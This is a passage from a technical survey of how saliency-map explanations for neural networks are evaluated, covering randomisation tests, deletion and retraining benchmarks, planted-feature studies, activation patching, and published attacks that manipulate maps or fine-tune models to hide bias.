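The test's result depends on how the scores are compared as well as on the randomisation. Binder and colleagues point to an early reply by Sundararajan and Taly, which showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the randomisation onwards, and SSIM was about half as high. The signed rank correlation was near zero in both cases. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

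Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Both versions changed as soon as the randomisation began, with a typical cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which have no visible structure like the outline of a bird. To score a word, they added up the scores for its numbers, and positive and negative values cancelled. So the same method can appear to fail the test on images and pass it on text.

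A method can also pass the test partly because of numerical error. Random weights probably made the Inception network's function less smooth, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that this makes the approximation to the integral less accurate. Some of the change in the maps may come from this error.

The choice of similarity measure can also change whether an explanation passes the test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in explanation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, a clear fail by that measure. But the two maps' most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative scores. For example, (6, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 6) have different peaks but a cosine similarity of 0.99. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because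 of Binder and colleagues' criticisms and reports the absolute rank correlation and HOG instead.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the network randomisation test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, which destroys the trained features first. The gradient-based methods did worse under this version than without the averaging, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain some of the gap between methods, but not most of it.

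The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before.

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of that output should also be less informative. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order.

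Nie and colleagues found that guided maps show more of the background when the network is random than when it is trained. This may explain the method's success, because more background could make a map more complex and so raise its score without making it a better explanation. In the new ranking, a map of random scores should come last, but in some settings it ranked slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

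Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tried changed at least somewhat after randomisation, so they conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that guided backpropagation fails because its maps hardly changed. These conclusions can differ partly because nobody has settled how much a map must change to pass.

### Random networks as a control group

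*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several methods of explaining networks, including saliency maps, that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

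Its proposed remedy is to use random networks as a control group. Researchers choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits its network, then compute it for the trained network and for B random copies:

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT, so their success was not evidence that training had taught BERT about sentiment.

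For saliency maps, the paper suggests T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the input. A map of pure noise would no longer benefit, because its scores would not predict those effects. However, a perfect saliency method would have T = 1 on the trained network and on every random copy, which gives p = 1. The procedure is therefore better suited to checking a particular finding about a network than to judging a saliency method. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar, since several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

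### What a pass and a fail justify

A clear fail rules out particular uses of a map. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps from one LRP variant had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Those layers turn features into class scores, so the maps can't explain why the network chose one class over another. They might still show which parts of the image the earlier layers respond to. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that a fail also applies only to the kind of network and task tested. A fail is most convincing when the whole network is random, several similarity measures agree, and the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values wherever they carry meaning.

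A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Sarpong and Commey describe both of the original tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels with the results would pass both tests. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, but the map would be worthless. A pass shows that a map depends on the weights. Finding out whether the highlighted pixels affected the output requires changing those pixels and running the network again.

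## Testing whether the highlighted features matter to the network

The most direct way to test a saliency map is to change the pixels it highlights and run the network again. Comparing the map with a human annotation can't replace this test, because the overlap measures only how well the map locates the object, as in the ImageNet localisation contest. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) therefore report the two kinds of result separately in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a paper on a successor to Grad-CAM.

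### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores that need no annotations. For the deletion score, they remove pixels from most to least important and record the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a low score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. For the insertion score, they start with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order. Here a high score is good because it means the probability rose quickly.

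The two-pixel network from earlier sections has a logit of 4 at a = 3 and b = 1. Setting a to zero lowers the logit to 0, and it stays there when b is also set to zero. In the opposite order, the logit rises to 6 and then falls to 0. When the logit is plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, with straight lines between the points, the areas under the two curves are 1 and 4. A smaller area is a better deletion score, so the test correctly favors a map that ranks a above b, since a raises the logit and b lowers it.

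RISE is also the name of the saliency method in the same paper. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class's probability high. On ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
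| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE may have an advantage because its maps and the scores are both based on the network's responses to masked images. The advantage is larger for the search methods that Gu and colleagues describe, which now have the best results on both scores. These methods search for the regions that keep the output high when everything else is hidden, which is almost exactly what the insertion score measures. Their maps do identify regions that affect the output, but the gradient methods that score lower were not optimised for the test.

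The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. A classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a blank canvas "balloon" because of its sharp outline. To avoid this, Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on deletion and more spread-out maps score better on insertion. It attributes the insertion result to starting far from the original image, where adding secondary information from many places helps. The paper treats deletion as the better score because its early steps stay close to the image under study.

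Many papers on Grad-CAM's successors have used two simpler measures. Average drop is how much the network's confidence falls when it receives only the highlighted part of the image, and average increase is how often the confidence rises. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left both out, citing a 2024 critique that found a flaw in each. The definition of average drop allows a useless map to get a perfect result, because a map that gives every pixel the highest score leaves the image unchanged and the confidence doesn't fall.

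### Retraining after removal

A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in a classifier's training data. If the probability falls, it may be because the holes removed important evidence or because the network handles such unfamiliar images badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, which shows that most of the information was still there.

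Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore compares saliency methods after retraining:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Removing the pixels highlighted by a better map should take away more useful information and so lower accuracy more. Hooker and colleagues included two controls that do not use the network, a random ranking and an edge detector. They trained five networks for each condition, on three collections of photographs.

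The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were removed in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until removal reached the informative features.

The table gives the percent accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food 101). The three SmoothGrad-style methods in the last rows use the plain gradient.

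| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad generally did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues describe this as consistent across datasets and amounts of removal, but their full results contain small exceptions. With 10% of pixels removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on birds (58.5% against 60.1%) and food (80.1% against 80.7%).

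SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two give nearly the same result when the average gradient is close to zero, because the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average. Both far outperformed the random ranking.

The basic methods did poorly partly because the test ranked pixels by their signed scores. The pixels with the most negative scores came last and stayed in the image, even though the network may have been very sensitive to them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. The signed rankings were no better than random, but that doesn't mean the scores contain no information.

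Retraining also changes what the test measures. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that relies entirely on one feature when a second would work equally well. A correct map highlights the first feature. After its removal, the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct map scores badly. ROAR tests whether the highlighted pixels held information that the rest of the image lacked, which can differ from whether the original network used them.

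### Information in the shape of the mask

The position of the removed pixels can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR replaces the object with a grey patch. The retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the patch, so ROAR gives the map a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real saliency maps. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels had been selected. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full photographs.

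Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12 + a little noise.

If some neighbours are also missing, their equations have to be solved together. The filled-in images look natural enough that ROAD works without retraining the network. With ROAD, evaluating one saliency method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

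ROAD also ranks saliency methods more consistently. A test can remove the most important pixels first, which should lower accuracy, or the least important first, which should not. A good method should do well in both orders. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods each way, and with a constant fill the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders.

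When Rong and colleagues used a constant fill, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods in one removal order and best in the other. With the new fill, it ranked best in both. Guided backpropagation without averaging did badly in both orders.

ROAR and ROAD can both give a saliency map a better score after a change that adds no information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished saliency maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add such information, yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

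They also construct an extreme case in which the correct label is the first of two coin flips. The original map highlights one flip or the other, depending on the network. A replacement map that always highlights the first flip contains no information about the network, but it gets the best possible score because removing what it highlights destroys all information about the label.

Blur probably helps with photographs because it makes the removed area more compact. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can still recognise a bird from half of its pixels if they are scattered evenly. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using the network to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

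This casts doubt on the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides similar evidence. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed a more detailed method on ROAR, and smoothing the detailed maps closed most of the gap. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside their scores.

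### How the fill changes the verdict on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined these choices in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a transformer on breast MRI scans to distinguish between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. A transformer divides an image into patches, which exchange information through attention. The researchers could therefore remove a patch by excluding it from attention, without choosing a replacement colour. They compared this attention masking with filling patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan.

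The table shows deletion scores for three saliency methods and a random ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights across layers, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
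| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, the saliency methods were almost indistinguishable from random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, all three were clearly better. Black was far outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so any black patch probably disturbed the network whether or not it covered something important. Someone who tested only with the black fill could have concluded that none of the maps were faithful.

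Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the strongest methods overall, but which one ranked higher depended on the details of the test. With attention masking, they tied on the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of patches.

Some saliency methods for transformers use only attention weights, which aren't tied to any class. To compare Grad-CAM with them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three classes. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the attention-only methods and close to the 0.512 of a random ranking. Most of its advantage had therefore come from targeting a specific class.

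The study also illustrates that a plausible map may not be faithful. In one malignant example, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores differed considerably. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models, but the fill had a large enough effect to matter in any similar test.

### Planting a known answer

Researchers can also arrange the training data so that they know what the network uses. For example, they can add a mark to one class of images, train a network that depends on the mark, and check whether the saliency map highlights it.

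It is difficult to make sure that the network depends on the mark. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks on images built for this purpose and found that some methods tended to highlight features that didn't matter. Zhou and colleagues object that in such datasets a network can often succeed in more than one way. In an earlier dataset they checked, each animal always appeared with the same background, and a network could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could be certain which one the correct map should show.

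To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of pairs of similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered only the photographs with a positive label. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, a change of brightness, a shift in hue or pixel noise. Only the alteration now predicted the label, so any network with high accuracy must have learned to detect it.

They trained 100 networks, of which 70 were more than 95% accurate on new images. They then calculated the share of each map's total score, ignoring signs, that fell within the area where the alteration could appear. This share should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best with an average of 69%, but a random map would have averaged about 40%, because the area covered that much of the image on average. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse than SHAP.

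This measure is strict because faint scores add up across a large background. Suppose a mark covers 2% of an image and each of its pixels scores 10, while every other pixel scores 0.2. The mark would stand out on the map, but its share of the total would be only about 51%. A person could therefore notice a mark even when its share is low.

Other results are harder to excuse. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share barely rose during training, even as the network came to depend more on the alteration. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. When a network classifies a photograph as negative because it has no watermark, the map may highlight something irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any saliency method before using it, by training a network that must rely on a known feature and checking whether the method finds it.

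### Looking for an unknown mark

People usually want a map to reveal a problem they don't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps can do this, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as reliant on the added feature if adding it to other images changed the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network the figure was below 10%.

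They compared maps using SSIM, the visual similarity measure used in the randomisation tests. If a network relies on the mark, the ideal map highlights only the mark. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network with the ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
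| Normal network with the same ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant network with normal network, no tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that all four methods picked out the tag when it was present and mattered to the network. But the second row shows that they also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both rows, as one would expect from a method that partly redraws the image.

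The drop from the first row to the second is more informative than either row alone, because noisy maps get lower SSIM scores. The drop was 0.20 for guided backpropagation, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and only 0.09 for the plain gradient. So the guided backpropagation maps reflected some of the network's reliance on the tag, although a reader with a single map could easily have concluded that the network relied on the tag when it didn't.

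The third row covers the case where nobody knows about the tag and the available images don't contain it. Guided maps from the two networks looked much the same, so they didn't reveal the fault. The other methods' maps differed more, but noisy maps from two separately trained networks would differ anyway, and someone with only the faulty network would have no second set of maps to compare. All four methods also had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

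Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some received warnings about possible spurious signals. Each participant saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation.

People who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3 in both cases. The maps made people less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can test for a concept such as stripes only if someone has thought of it.

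*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. The COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues is also encouraging, because saliency maps drew attention to the markers on the X-rays. But those researchers already knew that their networks did badly on X-rays from other hospitals, so they had good reason to look for a fault.

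### Intervening inside a language model

Researchers can also change a network's internal activity instead of its input. They often do this with language models, because it is easy to write pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna". If the second sentence starts with "Anna" instead, the model should answer "Tom".

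In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activity of every component. They then run the first prompt again, but replace one component's activity with its value from the second prompt. If the logit for "Anna" falls relative to the logit for "Tom", the component helped produce the answer. This measures the component's effect, so researchers can check attributions against it. But each component needs its own run at each position in the text. In GPT-2 Large, a language model with 36 layers, testing one part of every layer on a 15-word prompt would take at least 540 runs.

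Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (activity on prompt 2 − activity on prompt 1) × gradient on prompt 1.

This method is gradient times input with a baseline, applied to the network's internal activity instead of pixels. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Like any gradient-based estimate, it can be inaccurate for large changes.

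Relevance patching uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP, which modifies the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced it in *RelP* (2025) and compared both estimates with activation patching on a task like the one above. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, relevance patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

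Transformers repeatedly rescale their activity to a standard size, and LRP rules for transformers treat the divisor in this step as a constant. A simplified example shows how this can make LRP more accurate than attribution patching, which uses the true gradient. Suppose the output is u / √(u² + v²), with u = 3 and v = 1. Replacing u with 0 lowers the output from 0.949 to 0. The true gradient is only 0.032, because raising u also raises the divisor. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change in u, which is −3, and predicts a change of −0.095. Holding the divisor constant gives a coefficient of 0.316 and a prediction of −0.949, which equals the actual change.

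The gradient is sometimes more accurate than the modified rule. If the replacement value is 1 instead of 0, the gradient predicts that the output will change by −0.063 and the modified rule predicts −0.632, while the actual change is −0.242. Which rule is more accurate depends on the network and the size of the change, and the only way to find out is to run the interventions.

The success of relevance patching doesn't extend to guided backpropagation. Relevance patching holds a divisor constant, which preserves the sign of each contribution, so its estimate can still show that a component worked against the answer. The mask that guided backpropagation applies in the backward pass removes that evidence.

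## How a map can change while the prediction stays the same, and the reverse

Two networks that always give the same probabilities can have different saliency maps, and two networks that respond in opposite ways to a feature can have the same maps. Some examples have to be constructed deliberately, but others come from ordinary choices, such as whether a black pixel is encoded as 0 or −1.

### Adding the same function to every logit

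Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the probability of "dog" is

p(dog) = 1 / (1 + exp(S_cat − S_dog)),

so adding 10 to both logits changes nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can vary with the input. Adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, for every input, but it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. With a suitable g, a logit can have any gradient at all.

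Suppose a network computes the logits S_dog = 2a and S_cat = b for an image with two pixels, a and b. The gradient of S_dog is (2, 0), so the map for "dog" shows only a. Adding 5b − 2a to both logits gives a second network with S_dog = 5b and S_cat = 6b − 2a. The gradient of S_dog is now (0, 5), so the map shows only b. But the two networks give the same probabilities for every image, because S_dog − S_cat equals 2a − b in both.

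Integrated Gradients has the same problem, even though it satisfies implementation invariance. That condition applies only to networks with the same output, and here the explained output is the logit, which differs between the networks.

Using the gradient of the difference between the two logits avoids the problem, because that gradient is (2, −1) in both networks. The gradient of the training loss also stays the same, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny change to the loss can change its gradient greatly. Adding ε × sin(m × x) to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its gradient by up to ε × m for each pixel. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient can change by up to 10 for each pixel.

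None of this shows that the maps of ordinary networks are arbitrary. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g, yet the logit gradients of trained networks often have recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the logits partly model the data. They advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier's decisions. If there is no alternative, they recommend using networks trained with a penalty on large gradients or a related method.

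### Shifting the pixel values

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how the input was encoded. They added a constant m to every image and subtracted w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights w. Each unit then receives

w·(x + m) + bias − w·m = w·x + bias,

exactly as before. The rest of the network is unaffected, and the input gradient stays the same.

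One test used two versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, while gradient times input, basic LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps.

The two-pixel network from earlier sections shows why. At a = 3 and b = 1, its gradient is (2, −2), so gradient times input gives scores of 6 and −2. Subtracting 3 from both pixels and adjusting the biases to compensate leaves the logit and the gradient unchanged. But the pixel values are now 0 and −2, so the scores become 0 and 4. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 0 and −1, as it did earlier with a bright baseline, because zero now represents a bright pixel.

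Integrated Gradients can be corrected for a shift in the images by shifting the baseline with them, which keeps every pixel's distance from the baseline the same. Kindermans and colleagues found that setting the baseline to the lowest pixel value in the data did this automatically for a uniform shift, but not for an added chequered pattern. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust. The researchers also made several methods produce a map of a hand-drawn cat by tailoring the added image to one digit, although the digit was still visible and the network's output was the same.

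A uniform shift can occur without an adversary because people encode images in different ways, but the cat had to be put there deliberately. Normalising the data first would undo these particular shifts, though Kindermans and colleagues don't consider that a general solution. They also note that a cat is easy to spot in the map of a digit, while a similar distortion in audio or text could easily go unnoticed.

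### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the image. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet labelled correctly and let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They used gradient ascent to make the new map as different as possible from the old one, for example by moving its centre of mass, and kept only images whose predicted label had not changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it.

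Random changes to the input also altered which pixels ranked as most salient. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered each value by 8 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. But the overall shape of the maps changed little, so the result matters more to someone who relies on individual pixels than to someone looking for the brightest region. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) describes a similar test on handwritten digits. Random noise barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations from every method, especially LIME.

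The plain gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the saliency methods are broken. The sensitivity differs between the two images even though they look identical, so a correct map of one can be a poor guide to the other.

They attribute this partly to the number of pixels. Consider a single unit that applies a smooth function to w·x. If every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·x changes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a photograph with 150,528 values and equally large weights whose squares add up to 1, that is 388ε. This model doesn't fully explain the attacks, because all its saliency scores change by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only in a network with more units.

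### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like. They adjusted an image x′ by gradient descent to minimise

‖map(x′) − target‖² + γ × ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²,

where x is the original image and γ sets how strongly to preserve the output. On VGG-16, they tested six saliency methods with 100 images each, taking every target from the map of another photograph. A picture of a dog could be given the map of a cat with changes that were hardly visible. The classification never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

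Maps from guided backpropagation, one of the six methods, can stay almost the same when someone alters a photograph to fool the classifier, but that stability offers little protection against an attack on the map itself.

All the images with exactly the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any point on that surface is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction, and therefore the saliency map, without changing the output.

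For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs as S = v + ReLU(u − v). At u = 1.01 and v = 1, S is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0). At u = 1 and v = 1.01, S is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 moves all the importance in the map from u to v.

ReLUs create sharp corners like this one. They can be rounded off by using softplus instead,

softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(β × z)),

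which becomes smoother as β gets smaller. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that in a softplus network, the direction of the gradient changes by at most β × C times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the network. In the example, softplus with β = 1 gives gradients of about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502) at the two points, so the maps are nearly the same.

Using softplus only to compute the map leaves the predictions unchanged. With β around 1, this recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Attacks designed for the smoothed maps were also much less successful than attacks on the unsmoothed ones. SmoothGrad gave comparable protection but typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

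However, a smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that at small values of β, the gradient maps resembled those of LRP and guided backpropagation. Since those methods' maps can be almost the same for every class, a map that is harder to manipulate isn't necessarily more faithful.

Another approach is to train networks whose gradients change more slowly. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues tried three methods: weight decay, which keeps the weights small; softplus units; and a penalty on the Hessian, the matrix of rates at which the gradient changes. On CIFAR-10, these methods made the maps more stable when they added random noise to the images, and combining the methods worked best. Because the noise was random, this is better evidence of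 protection against accidental disturbances than against deliberate attacks. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) proposes training networks specifically to keep the ranking of features stable.

### Networks trained to have misleading maps

Someone who controls the network can change its weights instead of the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, give the example of a developer who hides a model's bias from a regulator instead of fixing it. They fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers with an extra term in the training loss that pushed the saliency maps towards a chosen pattern. The table shows the results of training the networks to produce Grad-CAM maps that highlight the edges of every image. A map counted as fooled if it came close enough to this pattern.

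| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps fooled | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy before | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy after | 71.5% | 74.2% | 73.7% |

Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the maps for two classes in images containing both an elephant and a fire engine. With LRP, the swap succeeded in about 95% of test images for VGG19 but in none for DenseNet121.

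The new maps might have been correct if fine-tuning had changed which pixels the networks used. To check, the researchers removed pixels from the images given to a manipulated DenseNet121. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the original map affected the manipulated network almost exactly as much as the original network. Removing the pixels highlighted by the new map did less damage than removing random pixels. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, and the new map was wrong.

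Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method that passes them can still be vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could get convincingly false SmoothGrad maps from VGG19 only by losing around 10% of its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

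*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why a network's maps can change so much with so little effect on its predictions. Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Training determines how the output varies among them but not how it varies in other directions, and most directions are of the second kind. The paper proves that if the realistic inputs form a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, then for any target map there is another classifier with exactly the same outputs on that surface and a gradient map within a mean squared error of d/D of the target, once the scores are suitably scaled.

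In one example, a bank's loan classifier gives a weight of 0.9 to gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 to income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the logit without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. In a chart of the attributions, only the applicant's finances now appear to matter.

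The weight for gender is still 0.9, but it looks tiny beside the other weights. Changing an applicant's gender and running the classifier again would show the same discrimination as before.

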